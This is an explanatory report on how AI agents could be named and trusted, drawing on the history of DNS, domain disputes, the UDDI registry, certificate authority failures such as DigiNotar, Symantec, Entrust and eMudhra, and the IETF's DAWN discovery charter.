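Paul Mockapetris designed DNS in 1983 to divide the work of keeping records for names. The root lists only the servers that answer for each top-level domain, which is the last part of a name, such as .com. The registry for .com lists only the servers that answer for each name under it, and the holder of a name keeps the records for everything below that name. A company can therefore add an address for a new agent without asking anyone.

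Domain names stay unique only because everybody starts from the same root, a file that lists the top-level domains. ICANN coordinates the file's contents, the American company Verisign publishes it, and twelve organizations run the servers that give out copies. The US government gave up its supervisory role in 2016. In 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's top-level domains. This would have been technically easy, but ICANN refused as a matter of policy.

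Most interventions happen further down the hierarchy. A registrar, the company that sells a name, can suspend it over an unpaid bill or a complaint of abuse. A court can order a registry to redirect a name, and because the American company Verisign also runs .com, a US court can seize a .com name from a holder abroad. In February 2011, US authorities pursuing illegal images seized mooo.com, whose owner let strangers create addresses under it, and took down about 84,000 unrelated sites.

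A supplier whose agent has a name under a software platform's domain runs the same risk. If the platform loses the domain, the agent's name disappears too. The manufacturer shouldn't treat a missing name as proof of fraud, and it needs a second way to reach each important supplier.

Agent Community's *Comparison with Alternatives*, which promotes the AID specification, argues for DNS over central agent registries because each such registry is "a single point of failure and a gatekeeper." It also counts the lack of a registration step as an advantage of AID, but only someone who already has a domain can skip registration, and a registrar or registry can suspend that domain. The better argument for DNS is that an operator turned away by one registry can usually find another. CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) reports 1,241 top-level domains from ICANN's 2012 round alone.

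### Squatters and look-alikes

In one 2025 case, someone used a look-alike domain and nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. In another, someone took over an e-mail conversation with a company and continued it from an address that resembled an employee's. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, handled both cases. Both are examples of the manufacturer's $50,000 problem, except that no agents were involved.

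Such fraud is easy because registrars sell names to whoever asks first, usually for a few dollars, without checking who has a claim to the word. Any check comes afterwards. Since 1999, a trademark owner has been able to file a complaint under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), and it must prove three things:

1. The domain is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
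2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the domain.
3. The holder registered the domain in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

If the real supplier complains about the thief's look-alike domain, a fake invoice would be good evidence on the second and third points. The first could be harder to prove, because a small supplier may never have registered a trademark and would then have to show that customers associate the name with the business.

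A supplier that wins its case can only have the domain transferred or cancelled, and gets no money. WIPO's fee starts at $1,500, and a case typically takes about two months. By then the manufacturer's $50,000 is gone, and the thief can buy another domain for $10.

WIPO received a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024 and 6,192 in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). But GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* found that decisions across all five organizations that hear these cases fell very slightly, and that WIPO's competitors issued about 44 percent of them, so WIPO's record doesn't show that disputes are rising overall. The figures also don't measure how many look-alike domains exist, because trademark owners complain only about those they notice and consider worth the fee.

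Some trademark owners abuse the UDRP procedure to take names from honest holders. Domain Name Wire's *2025 in review reverse domain name hijacking* (2026) reports 86 findings of bad-faith complaints in 2025, up from 56 the year before. That is only about 1 percent of the decisions at the two largest providers, but the UDRP has no fine for filing such complaints.

Agent directories will need a faster procedure, because an agent can send a thousand false invoices before anyone files a complaint. NANDA's July draft recommends checking new names for resemblance to existing ones. A directory could also suspend a suspicious entry within hours while a person reviews it. It should also penalize false complaints, since otherwise a competitor could have a supplier's agent suspended in the week its invoices are due.

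### Names without visible holders

Anyone could once look up a domain in a public service called WHOIS and find the holder's name, address and telephone number. When the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, ICANN allowed registries and registrars to remove personal details from the public record. Many also removed the details of companies, because that was simpler than separating companies from individuals. Some holders use a proxy service, which puts its own name and address in the record.

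The consulting firm Interisle found in a 2021 study of registration data that outsiders could not identify the holders of 86.5 percent of domains, up from 24 percent before the change. The old records didn't prove identity, since a thief could type in any name, but investigators lost useful clues, such as one telephone number shared by fifty fraudulent sites.

Registrars under contract with ICANN must now confirm within 15 days that a new holder's e-mail address or telephone number works. A thief with a working mailbox can still pass this check. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states were supposed to apply from October 2024, goes further. It requires registries and registrars to have procedures for verifying registration data, to publish the data that isn't personal, and to answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours.

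ICANN's (2025) draft contract for new top-level domains requires registries to give the public access to registration data, but that won't help the manufacturer much if the holder's name is blank. An answer from the registrar within 72 hours might help, provided the manufacturer can hold the payment that long and the registrar accepts an unpaid invoice as a good enough reason to ask for the name.

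WHOIS published domain registrants' contact details until privacy law restricted the practice, and then most of the useful information disappeared along with the sensitive information. An agent directory can avoid this by separating useful information from sensitive information from the start. It could publish a company's legal name and Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), and keep an individual's home address private unless someone shows a legitimate need for it.

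### Old names, new holders

A domain registration is closer to a lease than to a purchase. If the holder stops paying, the name usually becomes available again after two or three months. The next holder receives any e-mail still sent to the name and inherits the trust other people placed in it, because nobody notifies the companies that list it as trusted.

Lever and colleagues measured the abuse of this trust in *Domain-Z* (2016). Over six years, they identified 27,758 domains from public blacklists and 238,279 that malware had contacted. All of them had expired and then been re-registered for malicious use. These counts show that criminals look for expired domains, but they don't give the risk for an average one, because the researchers started from names already linked to abuse.

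The software directory npm, which holds the code of many MCP servers, had a similar problem. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan et al., 2022) found 2,818 maintainers' e-mail addresses on expired domains. Anyone who bought those domains could have reset the maintainers' passwords and taken over 8,494 packages. This risk arose without any change to the packages, while npm's login system worked as designed.

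New top-level domains may make it more common for abandoned names to pass to new holders. CircleID's *The TLD Fight Is On* describes strong growth in registrations but weak renewal rates, and somebody else can register any name that its holder abandons.

ANS is designed to detect a change of owner, but it has the gaps described earlier. A directory should also remove an entry's ratings and accreditations when the operator changes, and never give a retired identifier to someone else.

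The manufacturer can check the creation date of the supplier's domain, which is still public. If the two companies signed a contract in 2019 and the creation date is now in 2026, the name lapsed and somebody registered it again. But the date stays the same if the supplier sells the domain, or if a registrar auctions it before deletion, so an old date doesn't prove that the holder is the same.

### Zooko's triangle and the rival roots

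Many people have tried to build naming systems that don't depend on ICANN's root. In 2001, the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn argued that a naming system can have only two of three desirable properties: people can remember the names, each name securely identifies one holder, and no central authority assigns the names. This became known as Zooko's triangle.

| Kind of name | Easy to remember? | Securely tied to one holder? | Free of a central authority? |
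|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Yes | Yes | No, because it depends on the root |
| Fingerprint of a public key | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nickname in a private address book | Yes | Not outside that address book | Yes |

If two strangers both choose the name "supplier", something has to settle which of them gets it. A blockchain can do this by recording which registration came first. Namecoin, which started in 2011, used this method to offer all three properties at once.

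Namecoin was a technical answer to Zooko's triangle, but few people made real use of it. Kalodner and colleagues found in 2015 that only 28 of its roughly 120,000 registered names had nontrivial content and didn't belong to squatters. Names cost little to register, nobody could take one back from a squatter, and ordinary browsers couldn't open the sites. A Namecoin name would prove to the manufacturer only that its holder had registered it first.

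Rival roots also failed to attract enough users. From 2001, New.net sold names under its own top-level domains, but they worked only for people who had installed its software or whose internet provider supported it. Separate roots can also assign the same name twice. In 2022, Unstoppable Domains, which sells blockchain names, stopped supporting its .coin names after learning that an older project, Emercoin, already used .coin. Link Freedom Group has now applied to ICANN for .coin as well, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*.

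Some blockchain projects are now applying for top-level domains in the ordinary DNS root. *New gTLDs* (Guillon, 2026) reports that the Cardano Foundation has applied for .ada and Frax for .frax, which Frax plans to connect with blockchain names and payments. ICANN's *2026 Round News* reports that a study group on such connections began work in June. Until blockchain and DNS names are reliably connected, a receiver should record both an agent's name and the system it comes from.

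The last row of the table is useful to the manufacturer, which can store each supplier's key fingerprint next to a nickname it chooses. Its staff can then read the nickname while its software checks the key. This gives the manufacturer all three properties, but only for suppliers it already knows.

### UDDI, the directory that closed

The closest precedent for a public agent directory is the UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration) Business Registry. It listed web services, which are programs that another company's software can call over the internet. Microsoft, IBM and Ariba founded the UDDI project in 2000 and announced it that September with broad industry support.

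A company could publish its contact details, its line of business and the technical instructions for calling its services. A buyer's software was meant to search the registry for a supplier and connect to it with little human help. Microsoft, IBM and SAP ran linked copies of the registry, so an entry made at one appeared at the others.

The copies of the registry worked well together, but their contents were poor. Clark reported in *UDDI: The Weather Report* (2001) that about 48 percent of the registry's links were unusable. A Microsoft employee's blog post, *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), calls the project a tragedy of the commons. Anyone could publish, and nobody checked quality or had direct funding to do so. Companies saved themselves some work by leaving dead links in place, which made the registry less useful to everyone who searched it.

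Microsoft, IBM and SAP stopped accepting entries in the UDDI Business Registry on January 12, 2006. In OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition* (2005), the three companies told members of the standards body that the registry had "achieved the goals for the project." Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort* reports that IBM described it as a valuable aid for testing. But Tilkov (2005), in *UDDI Public Cloud Discontinued*, agreed with another blogger that the official account was "pure revisionist history."

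The registry showed that different companies' software could share records. But companies probably didn't depend on it to find customers, because it closed with little protest.

UDDI itself survived in smaller settings. The three companies kept it in their products, and Microsoft's *UDDI Services overview* describes its use within a company or between business partners. There, an administrator can correct a bad entry, and business partners already have contracts with each other.

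Agents remove one of the obstacles UDDI faced. In 2003, a developer who found a promising service still had to read its documentation and write code to use it, so few companies would switch suppliers automatically. A language model can read an unfamiliar description and work out how to call the service. It can also test a thousand links overnight and discard the dead ones. So there may be real demand for search this time, and publishers who gain customers from it would have a reason to keep their entries up to date.

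The other obstacles remain. A working link doesn't show that a company delivers what it sells, and somebody still has to pay to check that. The errors already found in ARD catalogs aren't encouraging either. The best evidence that agents had changed the outcome would be the number of lookups that led to a purchase from a company new to the buyer. A large number of registered agents would be much weaker evidence, because UDDI had plenty of entries too.

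### The contest for .agent

The .agent top-level domain does not exist yet. ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) lists 1,615 applications for new top-level domains as of October 7. Thirteen were for .agent, more than for any other name, and the applicants include OpenAI, Meta and Google's registry company. Some of these applicants may have switched to a backup name later that month. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reports that 1,610 applications remained in the round by November 17 and that formal objections can be filed until March 16, 2027.

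One bid for .agent includes a plan for checking who registers. Agent Community, a membership group, applied through a company called Open Agent Registry, and a separate nonprofit foundation would direct the registration rules. Nemethi (2026), in *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took*, writes that every name would be tied to an identified person or organization that accepts responsibility for the agents under it. Others could check from the name that someone had done so, but their identity could stay private until there was a need to reveal it.

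The rules would become part of the registry's contract with ICANN, which could then enforce them. A contract is a stronger commitment than a policy page, which a company can quickly change.

The group itself says a domain name doesn't make an agent safe. Under its *DNS Abuse Policy* (2026), the registry would send trademark disputes to the UDRP and would not judge the content of anyone's services. A thief who registers a look-alike through a shell company might therefore pass its checks, though the registration would give investigators a starting point.

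The group has asked for priority as a community. If it and its rivals stay in the contest, a panel will score its application, and it needs 12 of 16 points. Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* lists 6 points for the community itself, 4 for its connection with the name, 4 for endorsements and only 2 for registration rules. An applicant could in theory win with 14 points and none for its rules, so a win would not by itself prove that the checks are strict.

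In *Why .agent has to be a community bid*, Nemethi counts about 38 applications from the 2012 round that went through community priority evaluation, of which only five reached the 14 points then required. The community bids for .gay and .music scored 10, which would also fail under the new threshold, and both names now operate under ordinary commercial rules. If a community bid for .agent fails too, the name will probably go to auction, and the winner may sell names to anyone.

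The best model for the .agent bid is .bank, which admits only verified, regulated banks. Regulators have already decided who counts as a bank, but none keeps a comparable list of agent operators. The .agent registry would therefore have to check each applicant itself and charge a price that a small supplier would pay.

When the manufacturer already has a supplier's domain in a contract, a .agent name would add little, and it would give fraudsters another place to register look-alike names. If an invoice arrives from an agent at supplier.agent, the manufacturer should treat the sender as unverified until the supplier confirms the new name through the domain in the contract.

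## What does the history of certificate authorities teach?

The manufacturer can find its supplier's domain name in the contract, but its software needs a certificate to check that a connection leads to that domain. Certificate authorities (CAs) have issued these certificates to websites since the 1990s. Several CAs have failed badly, and browser makers have had to learn how to drop one without breaking part of the web. Organizations that rely on agent registries will need to be able to do the same when a registry turns out to be careless.

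### Any CA can vouch for any name

A browser comes with the keys of dozens of CAs, and by default it accepts a certificate for any domain from any of them. So even if the supplier buys its certificate from a careful CA, an attacker can get a false one for supplier.example by breaking into a careless CA that the supplier has never heard of.

Each additional CA therefore adds risk for every website. If each CA had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious break-in each year (an invented figure), the yearly chance of a break-in at one or more of n CAs would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3 percent for three CAs and 40 percent for fifty.

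### DigiNotar, removed within days

DigiNotar was a small Dutch CA that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed how an intruder took it over. The intruder entered its web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the network with the CA servers on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem.

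DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's subdomains. For weeks, someone used it to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The attack came to light in late August, when Chrome showed an Iranian user a warning because DigiNotar was not on the browser's built-in list of CAs allowed to vouch for Google's sites.

Investigators of the DigiNotar breach identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others. The intruder had controlled all eight CA servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on those same servers. Some false certificates might have had the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Nobody could list every certificate to block, so browser makers had to reject everything DigiNotar had issued.

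Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) adds that DigiNotar did not tell Mozilla about the false certificates for six weeks, although one was for Mozilla's own site. Comodo, a larger CA, had also issued false certificates that year, but it reported them immediately, and Mozilla blocked only those certificates. Mozilla at first exempted DigiNotar's government certificates at the Dutch government's request. The government then audited the company and withdrew its assurance within days. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

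### Symantec, too large to remove at once

In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer publicly reported suspicious certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. Symantec first put the number at 127. By March, Google had counted at least 30,000, issued over several years, though Symantec disputed that figure. Symantec had let at least four other organizations issue certificates through its systems without supervising them properly. Google objected that nobody could rely on the checks behind these certificates, whether or not criminals had used them.

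Removing Symantec immediately would have caused widespread disruption. Its certificates made up more than 30 percent of all valid ones in January 2015. In 2017 they accounted for 42 percent of certificate checks in Firefox, though Google noted that this figure gave extra weight to busy sites. Google also feared that so many warnings would teach people to ignore them, and that people would blame a browser if it was the only one showing errors.

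Google therefore removed Symantec in stages, set out in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). In April 2018, Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it would reject the rest, with a few exceptions. Google and Mozilla had originally proposed earlier dates for the first step, August and late 2017. The process took 21 months from Ayer's report, and for most of that time Chrome kept accepting certificates from a CA that Google no longer trusted. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

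### Entrust, removed for refusing to fix mistakes

Entrust's troubles began in March 2024 with a minor fault. About 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to a policy document. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), Entrust argued that the omission did not affect security and that replacing the certificates would hurt its customers. It kept issuing certificates with the same fault and proposed changing the rule instead. The rules gave it five days to revoke the faulty certificates, but by May 1 it had revoked only 55 percent.

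Entrust was probably right that the link missing from its certificates endangered nobody. But if a CA can't replace 26,668 certificates over a harmless mistake, it can't replace them after keys are stolen either. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of broken rules and unkept promises as the reason Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after November 11, 2024. Older certificates would work until they expired.

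Mozilla and Apple also withdrew their trust in Entrust, according to *Bringing Stability to an Uncertain World* (Nelson, 2025), a blog post for Entrust's competitor DigiCert. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in January 2025, and by September Sectigo had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system (Sectigo, 2025).

| | DigiNotar | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|---|
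| Main failure | An intruder issued at least 531 false certificates | Poor supervision of outside issuers | Refusal to replace faulty certificates on time |
| Time from public report to removal | Days | 21 months | About 8 months, for new certificates only |
| Existing certificates | Stopped working almost immediately | Stopped working in two stages | Worked until they expired |
| What happened to the business | Bankruptcy | Sale to DigiCert | Sale to Sectigo |

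### Who enforces the rules

CAs and browser makers write the common rules, the Baseline Requirements, in a voluntary body called the CA/Browser Forum. A change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by CAs and more than half of those cast by browser makers and other software suppliers. The rules cover how a CA checks applicants, protects its keys and handles mistakes. Auditors check every year whether each CA complies.

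Audits catch some problems, but auditors had approved both DigiNotar and Symantec. Auditors review samples and written procedures, so they can miss the one weak server an intruder needs. The rules also give outsiders a definite standard to check certificates against. A Chrome employee could see that the link was missing from an Entrust certificate and report the violation without visiting the company.

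The Forum can't remove a CA from anyone's computer, but browser makers can, through an ordinary software update. Few sites would buy certificates that cause warnings in Chrome. Google's policy requires each CA to benefit Chrome's users more than it puts them at risk, which is a matter of judgment. Google still uses this power often. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that Chrome will show warnings on sites that depend on certain CA keys from March 2027.

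A reader commenting on Mozilla's post about DigiNotar objected that Mozilla was acting as "Judge, Jury and Executioner" and harming innocent customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that no CA has a right to a place in Firefox, and that people who disagreed could use another browser. That is fair to users, but it doesn't help a website whose visitors mostly use one browser. Google runs both a browser and a CA, so it can remove its competitors from its browser. The best protection so far has come from browser makers publishing their evidence and discussing large cases openly, as Google and Mozilla did for months with Symantec.

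### Certificate Transparency and CAA

DigiNotar could hide its false certificates because nobody outside the company had a list of what it had issued. To fix this, Google engineers proposed Certificate Transparency, which uses the kind of public log that ANS later adopted. A CA sends each new certificate to logs run by different organizations, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Chrome has required these timestamps for all new certificates since April 2018, and Safari, Edge and Firefox now require them too.

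Certificate Transparency doesn't stop a CA from issuing a false certificate, but browsers that require it won't accept the certificate unless it's also in a public log. Someone still has to check the logs for false certificates. Google found one for google.com there in 2015, and Ayer later found Symantec's suspicious certificates by searching the logs.

The timestamps also let Chrome remove Entrust gradually. A CA itself writes the issue date into each certificate, and the CA/Browser Forum (2019) noted that CAs had backdated certificates several times to get around new rules. For Entrust, Chrome instead used the logs' timestamps, which Entrust couldn't change.

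A CAA (Certification Authority Authorization) record is a simpler safeguard. The supplier lists in its DNS records which CAs may issue certificates for its domain, and since September 2017 every public CA has had to check that list before issuing one. This prevents honest mistakes and stops a thief from choosing the CA with the weakest domain check. It wouldn't have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who could have skipped the check. Browsers don't read CAA records, so they wouldn't have detected the violation.

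CAA also fails if an attacker controls the DNS. *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that hackers hijacked three country-code top-level domains in October 2026 and that Google found counterfeit certificates for major services. Even if every CA follows the rules, whoever controls a top-level domain can redirect any name under it, pass the domain check and replace the CAA record. The same attacker could pass the domain check of an ANS registration authority (RA).

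### Why revocation checks failed

If the supplier's private key leaks, its CA can revoke the certificate. Browsers used to check for this either by downloading the CA's full list of revoked certificates, which was slow, or by asking the CA's server about a single certificate through a system called OCSP.

If a browser refuses to connect when that server doesn't answer, an outage at one CA takes thousands of sites offline. Most browsers therefore connected without an answer. But an attacker who can intercept a connection to a website can usually also block the browser's request to the CA, so the check gave little protection against such attackers.

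OCSP also lets the CA see who is visiting which site. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could estimate the number of victims in Iran only because DigiNotar's server had recorded requests about the false Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses. A CA could collect the same kind of information about visitors to any of its customers' sites.

Browser makers now do most of the work of checking for revoked certificates in advance. They collect revocations from the CAs and send compact lists to each browser, so the browser can check a certificate without querying a server. Chrome's lists are called CRLSets, and Firefox uses CRLite along with OneCRL, a list for the CAs' own certificates.

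### Shorter lifetimes

The other remedy is to make certificates expire sooner, because every browser checks the expiry date and an attacker can't block that check. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with 25 CAs in favor, none against and five abstaining, and all four software suppliers that voted supported it.

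The ballot also limits how long a CA may reuse an old domain check. Adding the two limits gives the oldest check that a valid certificate can rest on:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check at issue | Maximum age of the check when the certificate expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
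| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

If the supplier sold its domain today, it could still hold a valid certificate for it for up to 200 days. From 2029, the maximum would be 47 days. This is a large improvement, but a thief with a stolen key could still collect $50,000 in an afternoon. Shorter lifetimes limit how long damage can continue. They also force companies to automate renewal, which makes certificates easier to replace in an emergency.

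### Programs that aren't browsers

In October 2026, the web's defenses faced an unusually severe test. The Indian CA eMudhra had created eight certificates for signing other certificates, with private keys that were tiny numbers. Helme (2026) recovered all eight keys in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* and found that one was 4. A normal key of this type is a number with up to 116 digits. Since April 2025, anyone could have worked out the keys and used them to impersonate any website.

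eMudhra was in good standing at the time. In June it had endorsed an update to the Forum's rules, which members adopted in July as CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026). Its part in writing the rules was no evidence that it generated its own keys properly.

Firefox and Chrome blocked the eight certificates on October 17, the day their makers received the report, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident. Apple followed on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20. The logs contained no certificates issued under the eight during the period, so nobody could have used the keys against a browser that requires Certificate Transparency. eMudhra has since left the public market for website certificates, according to Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026).

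Many other programs check neither the logs nor the browser makers' lists, and nobody knows whether an attacker used the keys against them. Tsai (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, quotes an Apple notice that several command-line tools on its computers, including curl, git and python3, ignored both Apple's block and the revocation. They needed a later, separate update. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda expected the cleanup to have a "very, very long tail" of forgotten machines and programs with their own copies of the CA list.

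Agents are much more like these programs than like browsers, since developers usually build them from the same kinds of tools and libraries and run them on servers. If the manufacturer's payment agent connects to a fake supplier.example, no browser will protect it. The manufacturer should try the test addresses on the website about the incident with the software its agents use, because a warning in an employee's copy of Chrome doesn't show that the payment agent would stop too.

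### Extended validation and the two Stripes

Most certificates show only who controls a domain. Extended validation (EV) certificates, introduced in 2007, were supposed to identify the company behind it. The CA checked that the company legally existed and that the applicant represented it. Browsers displayed the company's name next to the web address, often in green.

In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payment company Stripe was registered under the same name in Delaware. Carroll then got a genuine EV certificate for the Kentucky company, and browsers displayed "Stripe, Inc" on Carroll's site. Registering the company cost $100, and the certificate cost $77. The CA had followed the rules, because companies in different US states can have the same name, but it later revoked the certificate.

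People also paid little attention to the display. In a small laboratory study in 2007, Jackson and colleagues found that it didn't help untrained users recognize fake sites. In 2019, Thompson and colleagues at Google described a large experiment in which Chrome hid the company name from some users, who behaved much the same as those who could see it. The experiment used genuine sites, so it didn't measure how many people a fake would have fooled. But the display can only protect people who notice when it is missing. In autumn 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the company name to a panel that users have to open.

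Software can compare the name on every call, which removes the problem that Thompson and colleagues found, but not the one that Carroll found. A program that checked only for "Stripe, Inc" would accept the Kentucky company every time. It would also have to compare the state and registration number in the EV certificate with those in the contract.

This works only if the CA enters the details correctly. Mozilla's list of Entrust's mistakes includes 322 EV certificates with the wrong state or locality for the company's registration. A strict program would have rejected all 322, though the companies had done nothing wrong. A developer under pressure to get invoices paid might then relax the check to the name alone, which would let the Kentucky company through. A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) would be better to compare, because a single code doesn't depend on spelling or geography.

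Software could therefore make good use of the company details that people ignored when the supplier is already known. But the manufacturer has nothing to compare a new supplier's details with. An EV certificate would still identify the company to sue, but that could be a shell company someone set up last week for $100.

### What agent registries still lack

The Baseline Requirements don't apply to ANS identity certificates, which private CAs issue. The requirements also cover only server certificates, and a calling agent is a client. Each private CA sets its own policy on checks, key protection and certificate lifetimes. The sample registration in the April draft by Courtney and colleagues lasts 214 days, slightly longer than the current limit for a website's certificate.

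Courtney and colleagues list a standards body similar to the CA/Browser Forum as future work. Such a body could write rules for RAs, but on the web, browser makers enforced the rules when Symantec and Entrust broke them. If an RA registers false agents today, the manufacturer can delete that RA's root from its own server, but thousands of other receiving organizations will keep accepting the RA until each hears about the problem and does the same.

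A working equivalent for agents would need three things.

The draft has monitors report to the RA, which is reasonable when an agent misbehaves but doesn't help when the RA does. Monitors also need to compare the logs with what operators requested, and to publish their evidence outside the RA, as Ayer did with Symantec.

**The power to withdraw trust.** A few browser makers could protect most web users because their software updates itself. The closest equivalent in the ANS design is the planned bundle of root keys, which the software kit would fetch automatically. Whoever maintains the bundle could remove a bad RA for everyone who uses the kit, but only if receivers' software checked for a new bundle often, ideally every few hours, and, unlike the programs in the eMudhra case, didn't keep private copies. The maintainer would also hold as much power over RAs as Google holds over CAs, so it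 should have to publish its reasons for removing an RA and hear the RA's reply.

**Honest operators need a way to keep working when their RA loses trust.** The draft's list of failures covers an agent whose host is down, a lapsed domain and an unavailable CA, but not an RA that receivers have stopped trusting. Suppose such an RA had 500,000 agents, about the number of certificates that Sectigo took over from Entrust. Another RA working at the draft's target of 1,000 registrations an hour would need 500 hours, or almost three weeks, to register them all again. If every receiver deleted the old root on the first day, honest suppliers couldn't send invoices until they were registered again. But keeping the root for those three weeks would also let thieves keep using the old RA's registrations.

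With signed timestamps from an independent log, receivers could keep accepting registrations from before the RA's failure and reject only later ones, as happened with Entrust. This wouldn't be safe if an intruder had stolen the RA's keys or if nobody knew when the trouble began, as with DigiNotar. For those cases, important suppliers should register with a second RA in advance and test switching to it.

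The manufacturer can also copy the measure that exposed the attack in Iran. It can record which RA each known supplier uses and refuse an agent that claims to be from supplier.example but has a certificate from a different RA. A break-in at one of fifty RAs would then endanger payments only to the suppliers registered there. A supplier that changes its RA would have to tell the manufacturer first, using the contact details in the contract.

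## Is a worldwide registry needed, and who would run it?

With a single worldwide registry, the manufacturer wouldn't have to record which registration authority each supplier uses, and it could look up new suppliers in the same place as old ones. But whoever ran that registry could exclude or impersonate any agent in the world. People who agree that receivers need better records therefore disagree about how much one set of records should cover, and they give four main answers.

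One option is a public layer for the whole world. Akhavain, Moussa and King (2026), in *Problem Statement for the Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named Entities (DAWN)*, argue that companies now find each other's agents through proprietary directories or manual setup, which fragments the market. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service* presents a similar case for ANS, an open standard that would add portable identity, verification and discovery to DNS. Supporters of ANS and NANDA want names and rules that work everywhere, with several organizations keeping the records. Neither system would put every agent in one database.

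Others would limit discovery to partners who already know each other. A company would then find a partner's agents from a domain name or key in their contract, and nobody would have to vouch for strangers.

A third possibility is a registry for one industry or group of companies, like the Open Banking Directory for British banks and payment firms. The members agree on the rules and on who keeps the records. Reid and colleagues point out that each member gives up sole control and that members' interests can conflict.

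The fourth answer is a government registry. Companies already have to register with the state, and only the state can punish those that don't.

### The dispute at the IETF

On July 21, 2026, the IETF held a two-hour session in Vienna on whether to form the DAWN working group. The organizers' slides, *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities*, describe a broad goal of enabling an AI agent to find another agent with specific capabilities.

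According to the minutes from the IETF (2026), Eric Rescorla, who wrote the current standard for encrypted web connections, said that discovery at internet scale was "not plausible". He considered it a completely different problem from discovery inside an organization, and asked whether the IETF should do anything in this area. Jonathan Rosenberg called worldwide discovery unsolvable and wanted to limit the work to discovery within a single domain or organization, where existing directory software already provides much of what is needed.

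These objections apply most strongly to searching for agents by ability. Rescorla's example was a search for anyone on the internet who can translate French into English. Thousands of agents would match, some would exaggerate their abilities, and somebody would have to rank them. Looking up a name in DNS is much easier. Another speaker suggested restricting the group to lookups from a name to an agent card, which "might be doable". The manufacturer already has its supplier's name, so it doesn't need the kind of search that Rescorla and Rosenberg rejected.

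Jari Arkko, a former chair of the IETF, proposed limiting the problem to how to discover something from a "known and trusted other party", leaving out random parties on the internet. This would require a directory server, a common data format and a way to make the first contact.

Other speakers objected to leaving out trust. Usama Sardar said this made little sense because some agents that a client finds at internet scale may be malicious. Rachid Bouziane wanted the group to define trust before discovery. Arkko's proposal avoids their objection by assuming that the parties already trust each other, so it doesn't help a manufacturer with a new supplier.

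Operators without domain names also had advocates. Steven Mih, who builds such systems, said that many agents have no domain name and asked the group not to make their operators "second class citizens". Ramesh Raskar of NANDA wanted the group to cover agents whose identity, card and running software are controlled by different organizations.

### What the October charter leaves out

The August draft of the group's charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covered discovery within a local network, within an organization, or "between organizations". Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group that approves new working groups, blocked the draft and asked in the IETF ballot how "between organizations" differed from "the internet".

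The charter that the IETF approved in October settles this by limiting the third case to "cooperating parties with trust relationships over the public Internet". For example, a company's customers or members could discover all of its agents. The group will write a standard for obtaining a minimum of public facts about an agent, such as its type, its address and the protocol it uses. For now, the charter excludes:

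- identity management for agents, tools and skills
- ways of deciding whom to trust, beyond the secure exchange of information
- indexing and searching across the wider internet
- catalogs of what agents can do

With such a standard, the manufacturer could call back the supplier's invoicing agent, much as it could with DNS-AID, but it still couldn't test the original caller.

The charter is better evidence of what experienced engineers think they can finish than of what receivers need. Éric Vyncke, the steering-group member responsible for DAWN, insisted on a narrow scope so that the group could succeed. A later charter may add the excluded tasks.

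Even the narrow version will take time, since the August plan had the group submit its protocol for approval in December 2027. The IETF met again in San Francisco in mid-November, but there seem to be no public minutes of a DAWN session there. Other groups are continuing to work on identity. Charles Eckel, another member of the steering group, noted in August that the WIMSE working group was adopting a draft on agents' identity and authorization.

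### Domain companies and the Cerf project

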